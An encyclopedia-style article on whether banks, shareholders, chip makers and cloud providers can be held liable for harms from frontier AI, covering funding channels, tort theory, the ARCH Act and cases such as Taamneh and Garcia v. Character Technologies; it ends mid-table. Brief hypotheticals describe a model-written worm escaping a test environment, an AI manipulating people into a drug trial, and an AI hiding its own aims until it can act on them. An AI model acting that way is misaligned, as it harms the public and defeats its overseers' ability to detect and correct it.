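# Liability of Financiers and Compute Providers for Dangerous AI Development

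## Who funds and equips frontier AI, and how law could reach them

Liability of financiers and compute providers for dangerous AI development is a topic in tort law and financial regulation that concerns whether businesses that fund an AI system, or supply the computers behind it, should be legally responsible when the system harms people or when a legislature considers it too dangerous to build. A financier here is anyone who supplies money to a developer or its data centres, whether a bank, fund, bondholder or shareholder. A compute provider supplies large-scale computing power, usually by renting out chips in its own data centres. The most relevant customers are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability.

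Frontier development is expensive, and most of the money goes into making new systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent about $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Less than a third went to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Some technology groups can pay such bills without outside money, but the others depend on suppliers who could, at least in principle, refuse them.

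### How money and chips reach a developer

Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, can fund frontier models from their own earnings. This is the simplest funding channel, but it is under strain. Murugaboopathy (2026) reports in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* that Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated $542.9 billion of cash from their operations in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $556.9 billion on capital projects. A year earlier, the same five had $143.5 billion left over after capital spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the full-year capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. These totals cover everything the firms build, so they overstate spending on frontier models.

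Developers without a wealthy parent company raise money by selling shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The month before, Amazon had committed $50 billion, and the chip maker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank had committed $30 billion each. Such investors are often called strategic because they want something from the developer besides a return on their shares. Investor demand has limits. OpenAI later sought another $30 billion and had raised about half of it by mid-November, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

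Anthropic has also sold shares to the public. Its Nasdaq listing on November 19, 2026, and a $26 billion private placement for companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia together raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors in its May funding round included Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, which manage ordinary people's savings, and Singapore's state investors Temasek and GIC. A law aimed at financiers would therefore affect many pension savers.

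Debt takes several forms, including bank loans and bonds. A bank loan is a contract with one bank or a small group of banks, which negotiate its conditions. Bank loans to frontier developers seem to be the least publicly documented funding channel, though Anthropic filed a credit agreement with its prospectus in October, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A bond divides a loan into pieces that investors can trade, so there may be thousands of lenders, and they may change daily. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt, the category that includes bonds, in the third quarter of 2026. Murugaboopathy compares that with capital spending of $75.9 billion and operating cash of $42.4 billion in the same quarter.

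Private credit is lending by investment funds instead of banks. It often goes to a special-purpose company, which exists only to own and lease out one asset, such as a data centre or a batch of chips. The lenders expect to be repaid from the rent, and the debt can stay off the balance sheet of the company that uses the asset. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an unaudited market commentary of June 2026, describes a similar arrangement, a reported off-balance-sheet chip lease of about $36 billion that its arrangers were then dividing among lenders. Anthropic has since begun a wider programme in which outside partners provide land and power for data centres and operate them, while Anthropic leases the capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026).

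Chip makers also finance their own customers. Nvidia did so by buying OpenAI's shares, and Broadcom does so by letting Anthropic pay rent with notes. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a quarterly fee for leased chips. Under an agreement that took effect on March 31, 2026, Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of those fees by issuing notes to Broadcom, but it can't draw the money as cash. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% annual interest in normal conditions, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of rent would become about $1.31 billion after three years.

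Cloud companies go furthest in mixing the roles of supplier and owner. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036 and must pay the difference if it uses less, as Mint explains in *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Amazon has meanwhile agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing, in portions of $5 billion that fall due as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity. Money thus goes from Amazon to Anthropic and comes back as cloud revenue, while Amazon keeps a stake. Part of that stake consists of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. (Google held such a note in Character Technologies, a chatbot company.)

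There is no agreed figure for what Anthropic owes its suppliers. Its minimum commitments to three cloud providers are fairly firm. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts them at $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Estimates of the total range from $518 billion, which Reuters drew from an earlier confidential prospectus, to MarketWatch's $807 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) attributes much of the gap to differences in what the two outlets counted. The larger figure includes spending that may never happen.

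### What a supplier can see, and what it can stop

Courts and legislatures tend to hold people responsible if they knew what was going on or could have prevented it. The channels differ a good deal in how much knowledge and control they give funders and suppliers. The table shows what is usual for each channel, though a particular contract may change this.

| Supplier | Can usually see | Can usually stop |
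|---|---|---|
| Parent group | Everything, down to code and test results | The project itself |
| Shareholder | Accounts, plus whatever its agreement entitles it to | Its own next investment; more if it holds enough votes |
| Bank or private lender | Accounts, forecasts and the stated use of the loan | Further payments under the loan; after a default, it can demand repayment |
| Bondholder | Published reports | Very little until the borrower needs new money |
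| Special-purpose owner | The site, the rent and perhaps the power use | The lease, if the tenant breaches it |
| Chip maker | Orders and deliveries | Later deliveries |
| Cloud company | The customer's identity, bills and hardware use | Access to the chips, as far as the contract allows |

Of the outside suppliers, the cloud company can observe the most about the technical work. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what a provider could learn from data it largely holds already. It could probably use billing records and basic measurements of how the hardware runs to distinguish a large training run from everyday use of a finished model, and to estimate how much computation the run consumed. It could not learn what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. A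 provider might therefore know that someone is training a very large model without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

A compute provider's power to intervene depends on its contract. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. That is faster than litigation usually is, but slow if a training run is already under way. If a provider without an exit clause cut off a customer on suspicion, it might face a claim for breach of contract unless a statute protected it.

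Shareholders can own much of a company but have little control over it. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold a class of stock without ordinary voting rights, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Mint reports that Amazon has no board seat and cannot send an observer. This structure would make it hard to argue in court that Amazon controls Anthropic. Amazon's influence comes from the money and chips it has yet to provide.

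Outsiders can see even less of these relationships. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' own 2026 filings and counted eighteen supply, investment or hosting relationships. Both sides named each other in only four of them. These deals are among the most closely documented in the industry because Anthropic was going public. A regulator trying to trace a private developer's funding would start with less information.

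### Negligence, strict liability and the corporate shield

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people sue those who wrongfully injured them. Under its default standard, negligence, a company is liable if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused foreseeable harm. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that frontier developers already owe this duty of care to everyone their work foreseeably puts at risk. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages millions of machines.

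Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but add that judges are reluctant to add new activities to this category. Their article covers developers, and they leave cloud providers and chip manufacturers to future work.

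A lender or a landlord is harder to hold liable, since it did not write the worm. Victims could argue that the supplier was itself negligent, but they would have to show that it owed a duty of care to strangers whom its customer might hurt. Or they could rely on secondary liability, which is responsibility for another party's wrong because one helped, controlled or profited from it. The form most relevant to suppliers is aiding and abetting, which requires that the supplier knew of the wrong and gave substantial help in committing it.

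A corporation is a legal person with its own debts, and limited liability means that its shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but are not normally liable for those debts. A fund that bought $1 billion of Anthropic stock at the listing could lose that $1 billion but normally no more, however large a judgment against Anthropic might be. Courts set this protection aside only in unusual cases, for instance when an owner has treated the company's affairs and money as its own. Lenders do not need limited liability because they do not own the company, and by default they risk only the money they lent.

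### One loan under three kinds of law

A legislature that wanted to change this default could impose damages after harm, a duty to check and report customers, a ban on financing, or a combination of these. To see how each would affect a lender, suppose a bank lends a developer $500 million for five years at 8% a year, and the developer spends it renting chips for one training run. The bank stands to earn $200 million in interest. In the third year, criminals use the finished model to write a worm that does $2 billion of damage. By then the developer has $600 million left.

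If the law only awards damages after harm, the bank faces no legal consequ
when it lends. If the victims sue the developer and win, they find that it has only $600 million to cover $2 billion of losses. If the bank took all the developer's assets as security, it recovers its $500 million first, leaving the victims $100 million. They will then want to sue the bank, but under the ordinary rules they will probably fail unless they can prove that it knew of some wrong when it lent.

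A statute could make the claim easier, for example by imposing strict liability on financiers. The bank would then have to price the risk. If it put the chance of paying the whole $2 billion at 1%, its expected loss would be $20 million, which it could recover by charging 0.8 percentage points more each year. At 10%, the expected loss would equal all the interest on the loan. The calculation is harder because tort cases can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, so the developer may have repaid the loan long before a court decides who owes what.

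A duty to check and report applies before any harm occurs. The bank would have to identify the borrower, ask what the training run involves, assess the risk and perhaps notify a regulator. Banks are used to such duties because money-laundering rules already require them to verify identities and keep records. A bank could usually lend once it had made the checks properly, but it could be penalized for skipping them even if the model never hurt anyone. The duty would also affect later lawsuits. Courts often treat the breach of a protective statute as strong evidence of negligence, and a bank that has read the borrower's risk assessment can hardly plead ignorance in an aiding-and-abetting case. Without the duty, a cautious bank may choose not to ask about the risks.

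Under a financing ban, the loan itself is the offence. The prosecutor or regulator would have to prove that the training run fell within the prohibited class and that the bank had paid for it with whatever degree of knowledge the statute required, but would not have to show that there was a worm or that anyone was harmed. In the example, the second point is easy to prove because the loan had one purpose. It would be much harder if the bank had lent the same $500 million for "general corporate purposes" and the developer had paid for the run out of a common pool of cash. Lawyers distinguish between direct financing, which pays specifically for the prohibited activity, and indirect financing, which reaches it through shares, bonds or general loans to the company. Broadcom's notes are close to direct financing because they can pay only for chips. A ban confined to direct financing would probably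 not cover the $107 billion that Anthropic raised in November, because that money is for the company as a whole.

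## Why hold financiers liable as well as developers

The main economic reason for holding a lender or an investor liable is that the company that caused the harm may be unable to pay for it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, even if it can pay part of what it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explained that this also weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because a court can't take any more. The victims bear the other $70,000, which that person has no financial reason to consider when deciding how much care to take.

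### What a developer stands to lose

Suppose a frontier developer would have $50 billion in assets left after repaying its lenders, and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. A $1 billion precaution, perhaps several more months of testing, would halve that chance. This would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm, so the precaution is well worth taking from society's point of view. But the developer can't lose more than $50 billion. Under strict liability, its expected payment is $0.5 billion without the precaution and $0.25 billion with it, so it declines to spend $1 billion to save $0.25 billion.

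If victims could recover the full $500 billion and the developer ultimately bore that cost, the precaution would reduce its expected liability by $2.5 billion, more than the precaution costs. Partial recovery could also be enough, because halving a 1% risk is worth $1 billion once a court can collect $200 billion in total. In this example, a second defendant would need at least $150 billion to change the developer's decision.

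Shavell points out that a negligence rule gives a judgment-proof company a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing after an accident. If courts regarded the precaution as proper care, taking it would save the developer the whole $500 million of expected liability instead of half. That still wouldn't justify spending $1 billion, but it would justify a precaution costing $400 million, which the developer would refuse under strict liability.

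Shavell also worried about companies taking on activities they should avoid. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. Under strict liability, the AI developer would likewise train its model if it expected the model to earn it a little over $0.5 billion, even though the expected harm is $5 billion.

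Shavell considers extending liability to third parties as one of several remedies. He expects it to reduce risk to the degree that those parties have their own assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. Suppose a lender makes a one-year, $40 billion loan to the developer, and a statute requires the lender to pay the $450 billion that the developer can't. If the 1% risk falls within that year, the lender's expected liability is $4.5 billion, and it would have to add about 11 percentage points to the interest rate to break even. With the precaution in place, it would have to add about 5.6 points. A lender that could verify the precaution would therefore offer a discount of about $2.25 billion for it. Together with the $250 million that the developer saves in its own expected liability, this restores the full $2.5 billion incentive, and the developer takes the precaution.

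Few lenders could pay $450 billion, however, so a lender can be judgment-proof too. A lender with $100 billion to lose would price in only that much liability and add 2.5 points. The precaution would then save the developer $750 million in total, and the developer would again decline to take it. A fund whose only asset was the loan would hardly raise its price. The lenders with the most to lose might well refuse to lend to frontier developers, which would leave the business to lenders that could pay the least in damages.

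### Who could act as a gatekeeper

A financier might also prevent harm by refusing to provide funding. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) used the term "gatekeepers" for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. An accountant, for instance, can block a fraud by refusing to approve the accounts. Scholars who apply the theory generally recommend liability only when four conditions are met. Penalties on the wrongdoer must be too weak to deter the misconduct, and the gatekeeper must lack sufficient reason to intervene voluntarily. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost and stop it even if the wrongdoer seeks help elsewhere.

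Because of the judgment-proof problem, the weak-penalties condition holds for any developer that could cause more harm than it can pay for. The motive condition probably holds too, since suppliers earn money from the developers they would have to refuse. Amazon would risk at least $110 billion in committed cloud spending if it turned Anthropic away. The other two conditions are harder to meet.

A bank can refuse a loan or attach terms to it, but a developer with other sources of money can use those instead. Anthropic's share sales in November raised more than twice the $40 billion loan in the example. Banks also have no particular skill in judging AI models, so dangerous development is hard for them to detect. On a loan of that size, however, a bank could afford to hire experts and make each payment depend on their report. A bank therefore has the most power over a developer when few others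 are willing to lend and it pays out the loan in stages.

A venture fund, which buys shares in young companies in the hope that a few will grow very large, may know more because it often has a seat on the board and can question the founders directly. But its incentives are worse. It may earn many times its investment if a risky model succeeds, while limited liability caps its loss at the amount it invested if the model causes a disaster. Removing the cap would help only if the fund still had assets to pay damages, and venture funds normally distribute their gains to their own investors. A fund's influence also declines as later investors buy in, so it may have little left by the time the company can afford a frontier training run.

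The cloud company looks like the best candidate for liability. It can switch off a developer's chips, and few other companies could quickly replace them at the scale a frontier training run needs. It can also recognize a large training run, but it can't tell whether the resulting model will be dangerous. Legislators could narrow this gap by requiring cloud companies to reserve a contractual right to inspect their customers. *The New Gatekeepers* describes this form of regulation, in which firms must also pressure or punish third parties that break the rules. The paper warns that a badly designed version would give private firms broad, unaccountable authority. That concern is serious in AI because Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power to developers that compete with their own products, and they could use a duty to shut down dangerous customers as an excuse to shut down rivals.

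Relying on cloud companies as gatekeepers has two problems, even if they are diligent. There is no agreed standard for when a model is too dangerous to train, so they wouldn't know exactly what to refuse, whereas accountants have a fairly settled standard for false accounts. Google and Meta also own the data centres they use, so no outside supplier can switch off their training runs the way a cloud company can switch off a customer's.

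### How lender liability can raise the risk

Making a lender liable may do harm, even if the lender has enough money to pay, when it can't observe what the developer does. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, modelled a judgment-proof owner, a lender and a potential victim, and found that greater lender liability could make accidents more frequent. The lender has to recover the cost of its liability from the owner, and it can collect only if there is no accident, because an accident leaves the owner with nothing. These higher payments reduce what the owner gains by avoiding an accident, so the owner takes less care.

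In the same example, the developer's owners have $50 billion to protect before lender liability. Halving a 1% risk is therefore worth $250 million to them, and they would pay $240 million for a precaution that does so. If the lender becomes liable for $450 billion and cannot tell whether the developer is careful, it raises its charge by about $4.5 billion. That leaves the owners about $45.5 billion to protect, so halving the risk is worth only $227 million to them. They drop the precaution, although it would have prevented $2.5 billion of expected harm.

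This loss of care is small compared with the gain that a well-informed lender would produce, so the net effect depends largely on what lenders can verify. A lender could audit whether a developer spent $1 billion on testing, but it would be much harder to find out whether the tests were any good. A developer that knew the discount depended on its testing budget might spend the money badly. *Environmental Risks* models banks that lend to potential polluters, and in that model a liable bank is more willing to refinance its borrower after an accident. Developers who expected to be refinanced would have less reason to fear causing an accident.

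Pitchford still found that partial lender liability and an equivalent minimum equity requirement (a rule that owners must put in a certain amount of their own money) were the most efficient of the rules the article compares, and that partial liability could give victims more. In a reply also titled *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, Pitchford (2001) added that a creditor's wealth and bargaining power weaken the perverse effect. Both vary a great deal in AI finance. A bank competing to lend to Anthropic probably has little bargaining power, whereas a chip maker with a long waiting list has plenty. Most of the evidence on which effect is larger in practice comes from lenders to polluting businesses.

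### Making shareholders pay

Shareholders are a more natural target than lenders because they own the profits from a risky model. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) argue that the usual arguments for limited liability fail when the victims never agreed to deal with the company. They propose that shareholders cover any tort damages the company can't pay, in proportion to their holdings. They acknowledge that the merits depend on facts that were hard to establish from the available evidence, and conclude firmly only that supporters of limited liability now have the burden of justifying it.

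Proportional liability limits what each shareholder owes to their share of the shortfall. A saver with $10,000 of shares in a company worth $1 trillion would owe $4,500 of a $450 billion shortfall, and a fund with 5% of the shares would owe $22.5 billion. Investors would account for this risk when buying, so the developer's shares should be worth about $4.5 billion less in total without the precaution and $2.25 billion less with it. Managers who cared about the share price would then have a reason to take the precaution. The rule also avoids much of the problem in Pitchford's model, because owners pay after a disaster instead of paying a lender more when no disaster happens.

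Owners can respond to liability by changing how a risky business is owned and financed. Hansmann and Kraakman report that tobacco and hazardous-waste companies put dangerous business into separate subsidiaries, and that chemical companies broke themselves into smaller units. Under unlimited liability, a subsidiary would no longer protect its parent, but wealthy investors could sell their shares to people or funds with little to lose. A company can also rely on debt instead of shares, which leaves less for victims after secured lenders take their share. Even under the proposal, a shareholder's liability would still be limited, because it ends at personal bankruptcy.

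Collecting damages would also be slow. In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki objects that proportional liability could take thousands of lawsuits and proposes suing whoever controlled the company when it did wrong, which usually takes one lawsuit. A trust and the founders' company largely control Anthropic, so this rule would probably miss Amazon and the pension funds, which have far more money. LoPucki's rule is easier to enforce, but it would recover less after a very large disaster.

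### Rules that leave financiers alone

Legislators could instead require the developer to buy insurance, so that an insurer prices the risk. For $450 billion of cover against a 1% chance, a fair premium would be $4.5 billion, the same as the liable lender's extra charge. Insurers have the advantage of being specialists in assessing risk. If they can observe how careful the developer is and set the premium accordingly, compulsory insurance gives it good reason to take care. If they can't, a fully insured company in Shavell's 1986 model takes no care at all, because the insurance covers its liability and its premium stays the same.

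Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares compulsory insurance with a rule that admits only companies with enough assets. The premium can weaken the incentive to take care, because someone with $100,000 who pays $10,000 for cover has only $90,000 left to protect. Shavell identifies this as the equivalent of Pitchford's effect. An asset requirement may therefore work better where insurers can't observe care. But it excludes companies that lack the money, even when their work would do more good than harm. In frontier AI, it would favour Google and Meta over smaller developers, whatever their safety records.

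Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, thinks that some AI risks are too large to insure and that courts should instead award punitive damages for near misses. These are sums added to compensation to punish and deter. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The developer would pay for those injuries and also for the risk, revealed by the incident, that a similar system would do something far worse.

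Weil's arithmetic depends on how often such near misses occur relative to uninsurable catastrophes. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If there are ten, damages can cover only ten times that amount. In the example of the developer with $50 billion, if near misses were ten times as likely as the catastrophe and a court took all $50 billion after each one, the developer's expected cost would be $5 billion, the same as the expected harm. If near misses were only twice as likely, the expected cost would be $1 billion, and the developer would again refuse the precaution.

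Few near misses may ever reach court. Weil points out that an AI system with aims of its own might behave well until it had a chance to achieve them, so there may be no near miss to punish. Developers also control much of the evidence. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Heavy damages for near misses would probably discourage them further, since a company that reported one could be giving plaintiffs the evidence to sue it.

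*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would cover the rest. Developers that a formula rated as riskier would pay larger shares. The formula might use computing power, model size and AI revenue. The proposal is based on American guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the obligations of a failed insurer. Friedman hopes that developers would monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on outside audits. The statute creating the scheme might need to exempt such agreements from antitrust law.

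In the running example, the competitors would together face $4.5 billion of expected liability. The precaution would reduce that by $2.25 billion and cost $1 billion, so they could profitably pay for it together. But if there were five competitors of equal size, each would save only $450 million, so none would pay for the precaution alone. They would have to agree on how to divide the cost and give each other access to closely guarded research. Competitors would understand that research better than a bank would, but they lack a lender's contractual power to withhold money.

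Friedman also considers whether a company might take more risks because others will share the cost. The cleanest safeguard is to charge the others only after the responsible company has paid all it can. He is reluctant to insist on this, because a bankrupt developer's staff and technology might end up with someone less careful. Financiers would still bear part of the cost under this plan, through the value of their shares in any frontier developer, including the safest one.

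### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The most detailed of these proposals is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, a draft statute for American states from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The computer worm in the earlier example, which did $2 billion of damage, would meet it. The bill covers developers that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, although the draft leaves that number in brackets for each state to decide.

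The ARCH Act exempts most financiers. A "passive investor, lender, licensor, or individual member of a governing body" is not a developer unless that person has day-to-day managerial authority over developing, training, evaluating or releasing models. Companies that supply computing power are also exempt if they don't direct or materially shape the model. Amazon's shares in Anthropic and its cloud contract with the company would therefore not make it liable under the bill, but a parent company that ran its subsidiary's AI research would be liable. These exemptions cover only claims under the ARCH Act, so victims could still sue a lender or cloud company under other laws.

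This does little to solve the judgment-proof problem. The bill would make it easier to win against the developer with $50 billion, but the other $450 billion would remain unpaid unless another frontier developer had contributed to the same model. In that case, each would be liable for the full amount and could seek a contribution from the other. The bill doesn't require insurance or a minimum level of assets. It even voids contracts that require anyone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the act. The drafters evidently wanted to stop developers from passing the cost to their customers, but an insurance policy is also a promise to indemnify. Legislators who adopt the text should explicitly exclude insurance from that clause.

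The choice of strict liability is disputed. Weil argues that developers who expect large benefits from AI should be willing to pay for the harm, and that they will slow down only when the expected harm begins to rival those benefits. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. Under strict liability, a company that must pay for all the harm its models cause, but receives only part of their benefit, may give up on models worth having. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, would go further in protecting developers. It would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

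### Harms too large to compensate

Every rule so far works only if the defendants can pay for the damage, and in the worst cases no one could. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that an AI system might help to release a worse virus. At the rate of early 2026, the five largest technology spenders would need about 22 years to generate that much cash from their operations. Making banks and shareholders liable too raises the amount a court can collect, but defendants lose nothing more once the damage exceeds that amount. For example, a lender that would be bankrupt after $300 billion of damage has no financial reason to keep the damage from growing to $16 trillion.

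Weil points out that the threat of damages also cannot deter anyone from risking human extinction, or a catastrophe that stops the courts from functioning, because nobody could sue afterwards. Punishing near misses could partly solve this problem, if there are enough of them and courts can estimate the greater danger they reveal. Otherwise the law has to act before the harm, by requiring someone to inspect the system or by preventing the training run. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main tort rule for AI but considers liability alone inadequate, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check how developers investigate and reduce these risks.

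## Lawsuits against cloud companies for what their AI customers build

The ARCH Act would still let people sue a cloud company under other laws, and some have already tried. They can sue mainly for aiding and abetting or under component-part liability, a branch of product liability in which the maker of a part can owe damages for harm that the finished product causes. Both claims survived an early challenge in a Florida case against Google, but the parties settled before any court decided whether Google was liable.

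### The test for aiding and abetting

Under the test in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), a plaintiff must prove that someone else committed a wrong, that the defendant actually knew about it, and that the defendant gave substantial assistance in committing it. It isn't enough that a careful company would have discovered the wrong, or that the defendant recklessly ignored warning signs. Plaintiffs can prove knowledge indirectly, though, for instance by showing that a bank's own fraud investigator had examined the customer's accounts.

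Suppose a developer's AI agents use rented cloud chips to attack a hospital's computers. The cloud company probably lacks actual knowledge of the attack if its monitoring software flags strange traffic but nobody reads the alert, and probably has it if an engineer reads the alert, works out what is happening and tells a manager. Without a legal duty to check its customers, a cloud company therefore has the same reason as a cautious bank to avoid asking what they are doing.

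To judge whether assistance was substantial, courts often use six factors from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 decision by a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The factors are the nature of the wrongful act, the amount of help, how long the help lasted, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, and the defendant's state of mind. In that case, Linda Hamilton lived with Bernard Welch, a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. She was not there and gave no specific help with the killing, but she had regularly turned Welch's stolen goods into money, and the court held her liable for the death.

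In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court used these factors as guides to whether the defendant consciously and culpably took part in the wrong to help it succeed. A plaintiff with weak evidence of knowledge needs stronger evidence of assistance, and vice versa. A defendant who meets the test can also be liable for foreseeable harm that nobody planned. In one of the Court's examples, a person who helps burglars break into a building at night can be liable if they accidentally set it on fire with the torches they lit to see by. By the same reasoning, a cloud company that knowingly helped a customer steal a hospital's data could be liable if the theft foreseeably shut down the hospital.

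### Why generally available services fell outside it

*Taamneh* arose from an attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on New Year's Day 2017, where a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American antiterrorism statute that covers aiding and abetting. They alleged that ISIS used the companies' platforms to recruit members and raise money, that recommendation algorithms showed its posts to interested users, and that the companies had known this for years and done too little to stop it.

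The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they played some role in its activities. But ISIS had used the platforms on the same terms as everyone else, and their algorithms treated its posts like any others. The family did not allege that the gunman had ever used the platforms. The Court compared the companies to telephone providers, which don't aid and abet drug dealing just because dealers arrange sales by phone.

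The remaining complaint was that the companies had failed to remove ISIS from their platforms. Courts have long been reluctant to treat a failure to act as aiding and abetting, and the family could not identify any duty that required communications companies to drop customers who misused their services. The Court added that breaching such a duty, if there were one, would not by itself amount to knowing and substantial assistance. A law requiring cloud companies to check their customers would therefore give victims only limited help with this claim. A company that skipped the checks might be fined or sued for negligence, but a plaintiff alleging aiding and abetting would still have to prove that the company knowingly took part in the wrong.

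The Court left some exceptions open. A supplier might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or if its goods were so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group would foreseeably assist an attack. The Court pointed to a 1943 case in which a registered drug distributor mailed far more morphine than normal to an illegal operation. The size of those orders was itself a sign of illegal dealing. An order for a very large cluster of AI chips may be similar in that few customers need one and some uses could be dangerous, but it doesn't show that the customer is doing anything wrong, because lawful frontier developers also order chips in enormous quantities.

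The family also alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS. This claim failed because the complaint did not state how much Google had paid or how many accounts had received money. The Court therefore did not decide how large a payment would have to be to create liability. A lender to a frontier developer could hardly argue that its help was too small, so a case against it would probably depend on what it knew and how closely the money was connected to the wrong.

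*Taamneh* interprets a federal statute, so a state court deciding an ordinary injury claim does not have to follow it. It still carries weight in practice because Congress told courts to use the *Halberstam* approach, which comes from general tort law. The Florida court relied on both decisions when it considered Google's chips.

### Google's chips and the Character.AI chatbot

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to chatbots playing fictional characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to it. In February 2024 he shot himself moments after a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones* asked him to come home to her. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

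Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA as Google engineers. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. In May 2023, Google's cloud business began supplying the company with the specialized chips that powered its model, and Google received the company's convertible note in exchange. This made Google both a compute provider and a financier. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology, rehired the founders and gave up the note.

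Google asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that an investor and service provider does not aid and abet its customer's wrongs. In May 2025, the Florida district court let the aiding and abetting claim proceed. On Google's knowledge, the court relied on allegations that Google researchers had studied the dangers of LaMDA, the model on which Garcia believed Character.AI was built, and that Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The court reasoned that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

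Google argued that nobody can aid and abet a strict liability wrong, because a maker can be liable for a defective product without knowing about the defect. The court disagreed, reasoning that Garcia could still try to prove that Google knew what it was helping to distribute, even if Character Technologies' liability didn't depend on knowledge. A supplier to an AI company therefore can't escape an aiding claim simply because its customer's liability is strict.

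To show assistance, Garcia alleged that the app could not have become a product without Google's chips. The court distinguished the chips from Twitter's service because Google offered them only to highly sophisticated customers and, according to the complaint, tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. It also noted the amount and duration of Google's help and the close relationship between the companies. The table applies the six factors to both cases, although neither court went through them individually.

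| Factor | Social-media companies and ISIS | Google and Character Technologies, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the wrong | A terrorist attack | Distributing a defective chatbot |
| Amount of help | The same service that everyone received | Chips without which there would have been no product |
| Presence | No link between the platforms and the attack itself | Not a separate part of the court's reasoning |
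| Relationship | Distant and largely indifferent | Former employer, business partner and holder of a convertible note |
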